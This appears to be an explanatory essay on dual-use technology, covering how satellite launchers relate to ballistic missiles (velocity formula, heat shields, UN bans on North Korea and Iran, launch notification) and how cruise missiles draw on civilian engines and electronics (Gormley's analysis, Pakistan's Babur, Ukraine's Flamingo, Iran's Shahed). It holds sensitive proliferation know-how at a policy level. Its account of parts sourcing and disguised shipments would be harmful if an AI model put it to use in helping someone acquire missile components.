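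Governments made it harder to reach an airliner's controls. In November 2001 Congress created a federal agency to screen passengers and bags, and the United States put more armed marshals on flights. The authorities also began to check foreigners who applied for flight training. Regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry, but nobody reduced an airliner's range, speed or payload. Boeing and Airbus went on to sell larger and longer-range models.

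Guarding access to the cockpit only works if the people inside can be trusted. In March 2015, a co-pilot of the German airline Germanwings locked the captain out of the cockpit of an Airbus A320. The captain tried to break down the door but failed, and the co-pilot flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

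## Can a satellite launcher be turned into a missile?

A satellite launcher is much closer to being a missile than an airliner is. The dispute is about how much of the missile a country with a launcher would still have to build, and whether other governments would notice the work. This dispute matters most for Iran and North Korea, because the UN Security Council has banned both from launching satellites on their own rockets.

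### Speed and range

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s. A missile with a range of 10,000 km, roughly the distance from Tehran to Washington, must be travelling at about 7 km/s when its engines stop. Both then coast, but the satellite moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away as quickly as it falls, while the missile is a little too slow and comes down.

Ignoring the air and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed that carries a warhead a given distance is

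v = v₀ × √(2s / (1 + s))

where v₀ is the speed of an orbit at ground level, 7.9 km/s, and s is the sine of half the angle between the launch site and the target, measured at the centre of the Earth. For 10,000 km the angle is about 90 degrees, so s is 0.71 and v is 7.2 km/s. (A real missile stops its engines a few hundred kilometres up, where it needs slightly less.)

| Range | Speed needed | Kinetic energy compared with an orbit |
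|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 1.7 km/s | 5% |
| 1,000 km | 3.0 km/s | 15% |
| 3,000 km | 4.9 km/s | 38% |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | 59% |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | 83% |
| 20,000 km, the far side of the Earth | 7.9 km/s | 100% |

A country whose best missile flies 1,000 km is a long way from threatening another continent. If it then launches a satellite, it has shown that it can stack several stages, separate them in flight and exceed the speed an intercontinental missile needs. This is the main reason a first satellite launch alarms other governments.

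To be useful as a missile, a launcher needs enough payload as well as speed. The imaginary 310-tonne rocket from earlier, which puts 10 tonnes into orbit, could throw nearly 14 tonnes over 10,000 km with the same losses to gravity and air. But a country's first launcher is usually small. India's first successful one carried a satellite of about 35 kg. Such a rocket could send somewhat more than that between continents, but a new nuclear state's warhead would probably weigh at least several hundred kilograms.

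The two flights also look different after the first few minutes. A launcher tips over until it is flying level, often at a height of a few hundred kilometres. A missile on the path that takes the least energy to reach a target 10,000 km away keeps climbing to about 1,300 km. Radar operators can therefore tell an orbital launch from a normal missile test fairly soon after lift-off, but not immediately.

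### What a launcher lacks as a weapon

A converted launcher would need a heat shield for its warhead, which would re-enter the atmosphere at about 7 km/s. The rate of heating rises roughly with the cube of the speed, so in air of the same density, a warhead fired 10,000 km heats up about 14 times as fast as one fired 1,000 km. A heat shield that works on a country's existing missiles may therefore fail on a converted launcher, and satellite launches would not test it.

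The Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, the R-7, was ready to launch satellites before it could deliver a bomb. In August 1957 an R-7 flew from Kazakhstan to the Pacific coast, but its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. The same thing happened in September. While engineers redesigned the warhead's casing, the rocket's chief designer, Sergei Korolev, used another R-7 to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October.

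Launchers and missiles also differ in the accuracy they need. If a launcher's engine shuts down late and adds an extra 1 m/s, the far side of the satellite's orbit ends up three or four kilometres too high, which the owner can usually correct or ignore. The same speed error moves a missile's impact point by about 6 km on a 10,000 km flight, but only 0.7 km on a 1,000 km flight. Winds and uneven wear on the heat shield then add further errors. A warhead aimed at a missile silo has to be much more accurate than that, but a nuclear warhead aimed at a large city might not, so poor accuracy limits how a state could use a converted launcher without making it harmless.

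A launcher also stands on its pad, often for days, where satellites can photograph it. An enemy who expected an attack could destroy it before it took off. Missile forces avoid this by hiding their rockets in submarines, moving them on trucks or protecting them in concrete silos, but a launcher designed for a fixed pad may be too big or too fragile for any of these. A single converted launcher might still serve as a threat in peacetime, but converted launchers would be a poor choice for a force that had to survive a first strike.

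A launcher's usefulness as a missile depends heavily on its propellant. Solid fuel allows a quick launch, and so do some liquid propellants. Liquid oxygen boils away, so crews have to load it shortly before launch. Other liquid propellants can be stored at ordinary temperatures, and the American Titan II missile stood fuelled in its silos from the 1960s to the 1980s. These propellants are extremely poisonous, and leaks from Titan IIs killed several people. An analyst judging whether a liquid-fuelled launcher could serve as a weapon therefore needs to know which propellants it uses.

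Solid motors are harder to make in large sizes. Workers cast the fuel inside the case as one block, and a crack or bubble exposes extra surface to the flame, which can burst the motor. A solid motor is also difficult to stop at an exact speed, so a missile designer needs another way to control the range. But once a country can make large solid motors reliably, it can use them in satellite launchers or missiles with fairly small changes. This ability is probably the part of a satellite programme that helps a missile programme most.

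### Missiles that became launchers

Most of the early space rockets began as weapons.

| Rocket | Country | First use | Second use |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-7 | Soviet Union | Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Sputnik, 1957; ancestor of the Soyuz launchers |
| Redstone | United States | Army missile with a range of about 300 km, 1953 | First American satellite, 1958, with extra upper stages |
| Thor | United States | Intermediate-range missile, 1957 | Satellites from 1959; ancestor of the Delta launchers |
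| Atlas | United States | Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Satellites from 1958; first American in orbit, 1962 |
| DF-4 | China | Intermediate-range missile, 1970 | First Chinese satellite, 1970, as Long March 1 |
| SLV-3 | India | Satellite launcher, 1980 | First stage of the Agni missile, 1989 |

Turning a missile into a satellite launcher is easier than turning a launcher into a missile. A launcher doesn't need the warhead's heat shield, it can wait for good weather, and the armed forces have already paid for its development. The flaws that made the R-7 and the Atlas poor weapons hardly mattered in a launcher. The R-7 took many hours to prepare, and the Soviet Union built only a handful of pads for it. The Soviet military retired the R-7 missile in 1968, but its descendants launched satellites and people for decades. The United States withdrew the Atlas missile in 1965 but kept flying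 the launcher.

Governments have also reused old missiles to launch satellites. The American Minotaur launchers contain stages from retired Minuteman and Peacekeeper missiles, and the Dnepr was a Soviet heavy missile that carried satellites instead of warheads. Under START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, a missile of a type covered by the treaty remained subject to its rules even if the owner used it to launch satellites.

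### Vanguard and the 1964 freeze proposal

In 1955 the United States announced that it would launch a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. The army offered a version of its Redstone missile, but a Pentagon advisory committee preferred Vanguard, a new launcher that the Naval Research Laboratory would develop from its Viking research rocket.

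President Eisenhower's advisers had set two conditions that favoured Vanguard. The satellite must not delay the long-range missiles, and the programme should emphasise peaceful purposes. The second condition also had a military motive. The administration wanted to fly reconnaissance satellites over the Soviet Union later, which would be easier if a scientific satellite had already crossed other countries without protest. The committee also liked the navy's plans for instruments and tracking. Historians disagree about how much the civilian image mattered.

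Vanguard's civilian image was weak in any case, since the Defense Department ran the project and the first-stage engine came out of General Electric's work on an army missile project. Choosing Vanguard over the army's rocket also delayed the first American satellite. In September 1956 the army flew a Redstone with extra stages more than 5,000 km, on a flight connected with tests of warhead heat shields. The rocket could probably have reached orbit if its top stage had carried fuel. Vanguard's first attempt to launch a satellite blew up on the pad in December 1957, two months after Sputnik, and an army rocket launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958.

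The US government chose Vanguard partly for its peaceful appearance, and it never became a missile, but part of it was used in a weapons programme. In 1958 the US Air Force put Vanguard's second stage on top of a Thor missile and used the combination to test heat shields for the Atlas warhead at full range.

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the numbers and characteristics of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. A country could have evaded a missile freeze by continuing to make nearly identical rockets for space, so the American plan also called for inspectors where satellite launchers were produced and observers at space launches. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. It had far fewer long-range missiles, so a freeze would have preserved the American lead, and it regarded foreign inspectors in its factories as spies.

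The first agreement to limit these missiles, SALT I of 1972, limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which each side could count from its own satellites, rather than missile production. Launch pads for space rockets look quite different, so the negotiators could leave space programmes out of the agreement. This approach worked for two countries that already had large missile forces, but it is less useful for dealing with a country that has a space launcher and no silos yet.

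### From launcher to missile

India's SLV-3 is the clearest case of a launcher that became a missile. It had four solid-fuel stages and first reached orbit in July 1980. Its project leader, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, moved to the defence research organisation in 1982 and took charge of India's missile programme. The Agni missile, which India tested in May 1989, used a solid motor from the SLV-3 as its first stage.

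The SLV-3 supplied one stage of the Agni and a group of experienced engineers, which was valuable, but India still had a lot to do. The Agni's second stage came from the Prithvi, a liquid-fuelled short-range missile, and the defence laboratories had to develop a heat shield. The first Agni was a demonstrator. In 1999 India tested the Agni-II, which used solid fuel in both stages and could be launched from a railway wagon. India took nine years to go from a working launcher to a first missile test, and nearly twenty to produce a missile an army would want.

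Israel went mostly the other way, from missile to satellite launcher. It has published very little about its missiles, but outside analysts generally believe that the Shavit, which launched the first Israeli satellite in September 1988, is a version of the Jericho II missile. South Africa worked on a similar rocket in the 1980s with Israeli help and later presented it as a commercial satellite launcher. It gave up the project in the early 1990s under American pressure.

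Japan is the best example of a country that could have converted a satellite launcher into a missile but didn't. Its M-V rocket, which flew from 1997 to 2006, burned solid fuel and weighed about 140 tonnes, more than the largest American solid-fuel missile. Japan has never built a long-range ballistic missile. It has no nuclear weapons to put on one, and it relies on its alliance with the United States.

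These cases involve government programmes, but private companies now build launchers too. Brockmann and Raju (2022), in *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry*, describe three ways this could help a state get missiles. It could buy launcher technology from a commercial supplier, hide a missile project behind a space company, or build a commercial launcher to keep the option of a missile open. They are most concerned about small launchers. As satellites get lighter, companies can sell rockets much closer in size to medium- and intermediate-range missiles than older launchers were. Small rockets are also easier to move and hide. If a small rocket uses solid fuel and its maker advertises launches at short notice, several of the differences between a launcher and a missile disappear.

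### The UN bans on satellite launches

In 2006 the Security Council ordered North Korea to suspend its ballistic missile programme. When North Korea fired a large rocket in April 2009, it said the rocket was a satellite launcher and so had nothing to do with missiles. Two months later, after a nuclear test, the Council adopted Resolution 1874, which prohibits "any launch using ballistic missile technology". A 2016 resolution stated explicitly that the ban applies even if North Korea calls the rocket a satellite launcher.

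Every rocket that can reach orbit uses technology that would also work in a ballistic missile, so North Korea can't launch its own satellites without breaking this rule. The rule comes close to the strong association claim, that any civil use is itself a danger. But the Council applied the rule only to North Korea and Iran, because of their nuclear programmes. No resolution prohibited South Korea from putting satellites into orbit on its own rocket in 2022.

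North Korea objects that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives every state the right to use space. It joined that treaty in March 2009, a few weeks before the launch. The usual legal answer is that UN members must carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, and that the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. This doesn't settle whether the rule is fair, since all five permanent members of the Council have both missiles and access to space.

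The difference in definitions has already ended one agreement. On 29 February 2012 North Korea promised the United States a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests, and the United States promised food aid. Within weeks North Korea announced a satellite launch. American officials had told North Korea they would treat such a launch as a breach, but the published statements did not mention satellites. North Korea went ahead with the launch in April, and the deal collapsed.

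The rules for Iran have changed three times since 2010. Resolution 1929 of 2010 banned activity related to missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches with ballistic missile technology. In 2015, as part of the agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, the UN Security Council replaced the ban with a request. It "called upon" Iran to refrain from activity related to missiles "designed to be" capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Iran argued that it had designed none of its rockets for that purpose. The request expired in October 2023.

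In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany declared that Iran was not keeping the nuclear agreement, and at the end of September the older UN sanctions returned, including the 2010 ban. States that accept this procedure therefore consider Iranian satellite launches illegal again. Iran, Russia and China say the procedure had no legal effect.

### North Korea

North Korea first put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, on a rocket called the Unha-3. Some governments treated the launch as a disguised missile test. South Korean and American officials still defend that view on technical grounds, saying in a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld that the launchers at Sohae, the country's main launch site, need technology similar to that of an intercontinental missile.

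Michael Elleman, a missile analyst and former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, agreed that the technologies overlapped but thought the Unha-3 would make a bad weapon. It was too big to move around, and crews needed days to prepare it in the open. Its upper stages used weak engines that burned for a long time, which suits a launcher because it spends much of its flight gaining horizontal speed. A missile climbs more steeply, and gravity slows it for as long as the engine burns, so a short, strong push works better. Elleman also pointed out that no country had turned a liquid-fuelled satellite launcher into a long-range missile.

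North Korea's later choices mostly support Elleman. It did not put a warhead on the Unha-3. The intercontinental missiles it first tested in 2017 were new designs that had a different main engine and could travel by truck. But its engineers had tested that engine in March 2017 on a stand at Sohae, a satellite launch site. The satellite programme seems to have helped the missile programme more through its test stands and trained staff than through the launcher itself.

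Since then technology has also moved from the missiles to the launchers. In May 2023 North Korea tried to launch a military reconnaissance satellite on a new rocket, the Chollima-1. CSIS, an American think tank, judged that the rocket clearly used ballistic missile technology and so violated the UN resolutions. That attempt and a second one failed. The third succeeded on 21 November, according to the Stimson Center's *Modest Beginnings*, which described no visible changes to the rocket over the three flights. North Korea had already had intercontinental missiles for six years, so it had little need to disguise a missile test as a satellite launch. It probably wanted the satellite, which could help it find targets for those missiles.

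As of April 2026, North Korea had not tried to launch a satellite since May 2024. *Villages Bordering Sohae Satellite Launching Station Razed* (38 North, 2026) reports that workers demolished two villages next to the launch site in March 2026, either for security or to make room. North Korea's new five-year plan calls for better reconnaissance satellites and for weapons against enemy satellites. According to Reuters, a sea pier at the site can take larger rocket parts than the railway could. CSIS reports that South Korean intelligence believes Russia has helped with satellites and launch equipment in return for support in Ukraine.

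North Korea also does missile work at Sohae, its satellite launch site. In late March 2026 Kim Jong Un watched a test of a solid-fuel engine, and photographs appear to show a test stand at Sohae. In July the South Korean journalist Kim Young-chul (2026) described satellite images of repairs to the launch pad, possibly for another reconnaissance satellite. According to *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine* (Zwirko, 2026), images in November suggested a further test of a long-range missile engine. An observer can tell the satellite pad from the engine stand in these pictures, but separating the satellite and missile programmes would be much harder.

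### Iran

Iran's case is harder to judge because it has two space programmes. The civilian Iranian Space Agency wants satellites for communications, navigation and pictures of the Earth and, as a lower priority, an astronaut in orbit. Arms Control Wonk, a specialist website, lists these goals along with the possibility that Iran will use the technology, especially large solid motors, for an intercontinental missile. The Revolutionary Guards, who control most of Iran's missiles, revealed the second programme when they launched a military satellite in April 2020.

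Iran's civilian launchers have a poor record. According to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Ambitious Space Program*, more than two thirds of the country's satellites failed to reach orbit between 2008 and 2019, compared with about 5% for the nine other space programmes. Elleman's objections to the Unha-3 apply to the largest of these launchers, the liquid-fuelled Simorgh, which also has a weak upper stage and needs a fixed pad. Engineers learn from failures, but the military could not rely on a rocket like this.

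The Guards' rockets deserve more concern. Their first launcher, the Qased, has a liquid-fuelled first stage and two solid-fuel stages above it. Kasapoglu writes in *Tehran Reloads* that the first stage probably uses the engine of the Ghadr, a medium-range missile, and that the arrangement of stages mirrors the design of an intercontinental missile. The arrangement is weak evidence, because any rocket that reaches orbit needs several stages. If the engine did come from the Ghadr, the technology passed from missile to launcher, which is the usual direction. The solid upper stages are better evidence, as is the Guards' next launcher, the Qaem-100, which burns solid fuel and put a satellite into orbit in September 2024, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

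The Guards develop and test solid-fuel missiles and launchers at the same site, near Shahroud. Israel bombed the site in June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Iran. NTI's *Shahroud Missile Test Site* says only that Iran "may have" developed launchers to improve its missiles.

In July 2025, less than a month after that war, Iran flew a Qased without trying to reach orbit. State media said the flight tested new technologies for the space industry, according to AP's *Iran sends a rocket designed to carry satellites* (2025). Sina Azodi, a political scientist in Washington, told Iran International that such a test gave Iran experience useful for missiles and sent a political message. A commentator in Ynetnews' *Missiles, intelligence and nukes*, discussing Iran's launches in general, argued that a war wouldn't change their timing because space programmes take so long to plan. Both could be right,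 since a government can time a launch to send a message even if it started the project for other reasons. But a flight that doesn't aim for orbit resembles a missile test more than a satellite launch does, because the upper part of the rocket falls back to Earth.

Israel acted on its suspicions by attacking the Guards' aerospace headquarters during the war that it and the United States fought with Iran in 2026. The Jerusalem Post gives three reasons why Iranian launches might threaten Israel and the United States. Progress on rockets could help Iran build a nuclear missile sooner if it ever rebuilt its nuclear programme, longer-range missiles with ordinary warheads could reach Western Europe or America, and satellites could spy on Israeli forces. The newspaper also says that the damage to the nuclear programme in 2025 had made it less clear how important the launches were.

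Concerns about missiles need to be separated from concerns about spying, because Iran doesn't always use its own rockets. Three Iranian satellites went up from a Russian launch site on 28 December 2025. They may help Iran watch its neighbours, but launching on a foreign rocket gives Iranian engineers no practice in building one. Foreign launches are therefore safer than Iranian ones if the worry is missiles, but just as bad if the worry is spying.

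The civilian programme has continued slowly in 2026. In February the head of the space agency announced that a new spaceport near Chabahar, on the south-east coast, was complete. *A Chabahar Check-In* (Lair, 2026) explains that this was only the first of three phases, meant for solid-fuel launchers, and that the buildings looked much more modest than the agency's models. In July the agency was still expecting to open the site within months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian Space Agency head announces ongoing development in satellites, data*. The first launches of a 24-satellite communications network are due in early 2027, according to *Iran's orbital game-changer* (2026) from Press TV, which is Iranian state television. In September the agency said it was preparing the first of those satellites and an imaging satellite, according to Press TV's *Iran space agency says readying Pars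 2 satellite, Martyr Soleimani constellation* (2026).

### Advance notice of launches

Launchers and missiles look most alike just after lift-off, when a country with nuclear weapons may have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a large research rocket rise from the coast of Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin before the rocket's path showed it was harmless.

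Advance notice of launches deals with this danger without settling whether a rocket is a missile. In *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), Alberque, Pomper and colleagues argue that such notice matters more now that the United States and Russia lack strong arms control agreements. The two countries have exchanged notices of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement with 145 member states, covers both missiles and satellite launchers. But it sets no clear deadline for notice and does not firmly define the rockets it covers, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out.

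On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a ballistic missile into the Pacific. It came down about 300 km east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had warned them, but the United States complained that nobody got more than two hours' notice and that some of the countries concerned got none.

On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments responded at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finnish Foreign Ministry, 2026), they ask all countries to announce launches of intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and satellite launchers at least 24 hours ahead. Each notice should give the general class of the rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Governments should also warn pilots and ships, including those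 near where parts may fall. The signatories say that none of this limits anyone's military development.

A state can give full notice of a satellite launch and still use what it learns to build a missile. North Korea has usually told Japan or the UN's shipping agency about its satellite launches, but not about its missile tests. In November 2023 it launched a satellite more than an hour before its announced launch period began at midnight.

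China, which does not belong to the Hague Code, rejected the statement. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called the July warnings a gesture of goodwill and accused the United States of "blatant double standards", according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). Iran and North Korea do not belong to the code either.

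## Can a cruise missile be built from civilian parts?

Governments can watch for a new ballistic missile because its makers have to test large rocket motors and then fly it in view of satellites and radar. A new cruise missile is much harder to spot because it is small, flies low, and has an engine and electronics that resemble those of ordinary aircraft. Civilian suppliers can provide most of what a cruise missile needs to fly, but much less of what it needs to get past air defences and destroy its target.

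### Which parts have civilian counterparts

Most cruise missiles fly below the speed of sound and are powered by a turbojet or a turbofan (Hoffmann, 2021, *Cruise missile proliferation*). A turbojet sends all its intake air through a hot core, where fuel burns. A turbofan sends some of the air around the core, which makes the exhaust slower and cooler and saves fuel. Civil aircraft have used both. A missile that flies at three times the speed of sound usually needs a ramjet, which has no compressor and relies on the missile's speed to compress the air. Airlines have no use for ramjets, so a state that wants fast missiles gets less help from civil aviation.

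The inertial sensors and satellite navigation that keep most modern missiles on their route are much like an airliner's. Terminal guidance, which makes the final corrections, uses a radar, a heat sensor or a camera that recognises the target. A missile needs terminal guidance to hit a moving ship, but it can hit a building with known coordinates without it if its satellite signal holds.

| Function | Closest civilian counterpart | What is still missing |
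|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | Small jet engines, piston engines of light aircraft | Compact engines that suit low altitude; supersonic speed |
| Navigation on the way | Satellite receivers, inertial sensors | Resistance to jamming |
| Flight control | Autopilots of aircraft and drones | Fast flight close to the ground |
| Airframe | Structures of light aircraft and drones | A shape that is hard to see on radar |
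| Finding the target | Cameras, image-recognition software | Sensors that work in bad weather and against decoys |
| Mission planning | Commercial satellite images, digital maps | Current knowledge of where the air defences are |
| Warhead | None | The whole device |
| Launch | Trucks | Rocket boosters; fittings for warships, submarines and combat aircraft |

Although explosives have many civilian uses, warheads have none, and designers have to match them to the target. According to Hoffmann, the United States learned in its first war with Iraq that fragmentation warheads do little damage to bunkers.

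Vaynman and Volpe rate cruise missiles as easy to distinguish from civilian technology once armed forces deploy them, because they have an unusual shape and normally sit on bombers, warships or military trucks. They are harder to distinguish during development, because small jet engines and guidance units in a workshop could equally belong to an aircraft project.

### Gormley's argument

Dennis Gormley, an American analyst who had run a US Army laboratory's foreign intelligence work, spent much of his career warning about this. His book *Missile Contagion* (2008) is the best-known version of the argument, but he had set out most of it ten years earlier in *Transfer Pathways for Cruise Missiles*, a paper for a commission on missile threats to the United States. The paper started from the fact that few countries had good land-attack cruise missiles. More than 70 countries owned anti-ship missiles,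 some 75,000 in all, but hitting a particular building hundreds of kilometres inland required terrain-matching guidance, which export controls had kept scarce.

Satellite navigation removed this barrier. Gormley estimated that the new commercial guidance was at least ten times as accurate as the guidance in a ballistic missile and cost at most half as much. Buyers could also get route-planning software and satellite images that showed objects a metre across. Gormley (2002) also listed unregulated flight management systems for converting aircraft.

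He also expected other governments to notice late. US intelligence agencies thought they would have at least five years' warning of a new intercontinental ballistic missile. They could not count on as much warning of a cruise missile, because its makers can combine the work with an aircraft programme. The Missile Technology Control Regime deliberately excludes crewed aircraft, so a country could buy many of the parts openly.

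Gormley (2012), in *Cruise Missiles and NATO Missile Defense*, concludes that commercial components are necessary for the spread of land-attack missiles but not sufficient without highly skilled people. He thought the slow step was getting an engine, a guidance system and an airframe to work together reliably, which few engineers outside the main industrial powers had done. He found the need for expertise encouraging, because governments might be able to restrict expert help even if they could no longer restrict the parts.

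The timing supports him. In 1992 another analyst, Seth Carus, predicted that developing countries would inevitably begin acquiring land-attack cruise missiles during the 1990s. The commercial technology became available as expected, but most of the new missiles did not appear until 2004 to 2007, when India, Pakistan, China, Taiwan, South Korea and Iran tested or announced them.

The late rush was partly due to demand. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened a target, but American sensors did not detect any of the five crude cruise missiles that Iraq fired. Other governments concluded that cruise missiles could get past defenses built to stop ballistic missiles. After Pakistan's first cruise missile test, President Pervez Musharraf said on television that the weapon "cannot be intercepted". Governments that had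 been content with ballistic missiles now had a reason to want both, regardless of which civilian electronics they could buy.

### Iraq's Silkworm and Pakistan's Babur

In 2002 Iraq tried to turn the HY-2, a Chinese anti-ship missile of the Silkworm family, into a land-attack missile with a range of 1,000 km. Its engineers had already spent years extending the missile's range from 100 to 150 km. After six months on the new project, by their own account, they had produced little more than a computer simulation of how their chosen engine might work in the missile.

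Gormley had led a study of this kind of conversion for the US government in 1997. It estimated that a country like Iraq or Iran would need 6 to 10 years to develop the missile and bring it into service, depending on how much foreign help it got. Donald Rumsfeld, who chaired the commission that heard the results, thought it would take a year at most. The Iraqi engineers themselves estimated three to five years, which Gormley considered too optimistic. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated the country's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, Iraq stopped the project in late 2002 to hide it from UN inspectors. The estimates were therefore never fully tested, though the project's first six months strongly suggest that Rumsfeld's was too short.

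Even a bad cruise missile can cause trouble, however. Iraq fired five cruise missiles in 2003, including converted anti-ship missiles. One came close to a US Marine command post, and the others did little damage. But Patriot crews, who until then had orders to deal only with steeply falling ballistic missiles, now had to watch for low-flying objects too. That change contributed to a series of friendly-fire incidents that destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew.

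Pakistan got much further. In August 2005 it tested the Babur, a ground-launched missile with a stated range of 700 km, and surprised most outside analysts. According to Vaynman and Volpe, Pakistan was able to keep the programme largely secret because the work went on alongside conventional aircraft production. Gormley had predicted this kind of concealment. The case is limited evidence about civil aviation, though, because Pakistan's aircraft factories mainly make and repair military aircraft.

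Pakistan describes the Babur as its own work, but Gormley saw Chinese "fingerprints" all over it. Several American Tomahawks fired at Afghanistan in 1998 also came down in Pakistan, and many analysts suspect that engineers there studied them. Most of the other new missiles also depended on foreign help. Russian engineers helped China with an engine and India with the BrahMos, Israel helped India with a slower missile, and Taiwan obtained American technology. Iran bought twelve Soviet-designed Kh-55 missiles through arms dealers in Ukraine in 2001, probably to take apart and copy.

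So the countries that succeeded had help from a state that already made missiles, and the one that struggled was under sanctions. This fits Gormley's view that skill was the bottleneck but doesn't prove it, because a country that sends engineers may supply engines as well, and outsiders rarely know which made the difference.

### Which states build better missiles

Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Climbing the Ladder*, studied the question statistically, using data on every land-attack cruise missile that national armed forces deployed between 1991 and 2015. States that own such missiles differ in many ways from states that don't, so comparing only the owners could be misleading. The researchers therefore used a two-step model that first estimates which states get cruise missiles, and then what makes an owner's missiles more sophisticated.

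They found that owners had more advanced missiles if they faced greater insecurity or had scientific and technical expertise from related technologies. Very authoritarian and very democratic states also had more advanced missiles than those in between. Gormley would have expected the finding on expertise, since a team that has already made one complicated weapon has practice in fitting systems together.

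Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which exists to stop missiles spreading, also had more sophisticated missiles, most likely because many were advanced arms producers before they joined. Membership may also make it easier to trade with other members, and the correlation alone can't show which explanation is right. None of these factors measures access to commercial parts, so the study supports the part of Gormley's argument about people but does not test the part about components. Its data also stop in 2015, several years before the war that has tested those components hardest.

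### The Flamingo's engine

In August 2025 Ukraine revealed the FP-5 Flamingo, a large cruise missile. Its maker, Fire Point, began as a start-up making weapons in a garage, and its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, trained as an architect, according to TWZ's *Ukraine’s Fire Point CEO On How It’s Making Missiles And Drones*. Terekh says the missile went from first idea to first combat use in less than nine months (Militarnyi, *Flamingo Cruise Missile Created and Battle-Tested in Under 9 Months*). President Zelensky said its range is 3,000 km, Janes reported. The warhead weighs 1,150 kg.

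The engine is indirectly related to one used in an airliner. The original AI-25 powered the Yak-40, a small Soviet airliner with about 30 seats. According to NV, the first Flamingos used a later version, the AI-25TL. A presentation by the engine's designer, Ivchenko corporation (2015), lists that version under the L-39, a military jet trainer.

To use an engine this large, Fire Point mounted it on top of a missile much bigger than the Tomahawk. The Flamingo weighs about six tonnes, more than four times as much as a Tomahawk, and its AI-25TL engine produces 16.9 kilonewtons of thrust, about six times as much as the Tomahawk's engine. A large missile with an exposed engine is easier for radar to detect, but the design let Fire Point start with existing engines.

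Fire Point could use some engines that were too worn to be safe in a piloted aircraft, because a missile's engine has to run for only a few hours. In Militarnyi's *Fire Point to Create New Engine for Flamingo Cruise Missiles*, the chief designer, Denys Shtilerman, describes how the company quietly bought used engines through other firms. Militarnyi's *Fire Point Localizes Production of Jet Engines for Cruise Missiles* reports that the company also recovered several months' supply from a landfill, and that Soviet-era factories made more than 6,000 engines of this model.

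Each missile uses up an engine, so the 6,000 engines ever made would last five and a half years at three missiles a day, and less than two and a half at seven a day, even if Fire Point could find every one. Kyiv Post reported that in 2025 the company was making about two missiles a day and planned to reach seven by October. By March 2026 it was making three, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Flamingo missile output to increase soon* (2026), and Shtilerman said output would grow when the missile got its own engine. Output was still about 90 a month in July, according to 24 Канал's *Українська компанія Fire Point може виробляти до 90 легендарних ракет "Фламінго" щомісяця* (2026). Brombach (2026), in *Ukrainas Flamingo-missiler kan ha fått ny motor*, thought supplies of the original engine had probably become very limited.

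Fire Point has tested the missile with five types of engine and has developed its own with help from the bureau that designed the AI-25. The new engine is meant for low-altitude flight. Terekh found it harder to create than the missile, according to Korabelov.info's *Fire Point built a turbojet engine for Flamingo*. In August the company was assembling the first ten prototypes and hoped to start series production in 2027. The civilian engine therefore saved Fire Point perhaps two years at the start, but the company still had to learn how to make engines.

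Nine months is much shorter than Gormley's 6 to 10 years, but his estimate was for Iraq or Iran in the 1990s, whereas Ukraine inherited a large part of the Soviet aerospace industry, with engine designers and missile engineers still at work. He also counted the time until a reliable missile was in regular service, and the first Flamingos were not reliable. Korshak (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s New Carbon Fiber Budget Missile Delivers Hits and Damage* that most failed to reach their targets until June 2026, when three out of five hit the Barrikady arms plant in Russia. Analysts credited better tactics and low-altitude routes. Mission planning, which Ukraine could not buy with the engine, seems to have taken longer to get right than the airframe.

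### Iran's Shahed drones

The Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that Russia has used against Ukraine since 2022, relies much more on civilian parts. It has a propeller, flies at less than 200 km/h and carries a warhead of about 50 kg in its basic form. The basic Shahed meets Hoffmann's definition of a cruise missile, because it has an air-breathing engine and flies a fairly direct path to a target at long range. Hoffmann tries to distinguish such drones from cruise missiles because they usually circle over an area looking for something to attack, but the basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch.

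The Shahed has a small four-cylinder piston engine, the MD-550. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found on battlefields, identified it as an Iranian copy of the German Limbach L550. Limbach is best known for its motor glider and light aircraft engines. Iran seems to have obtained the design in the 2000s.

Russia now makes the drone itself. In September 2024 Reuters reported that a Russian state company was producing a similar model, the Garpiya, with engines from a Chinese firm in Xiamen. The United States sanctioned that firm the next month. By July 2025, Reuters had found that engines were still reaching the Russian factory from China, through a different company and described in the paperwork as industrial cooling units. A customs officer who opened the crate would have had to tell one small piston engine from another, and selling the same engine to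 a flying club would have been legal.

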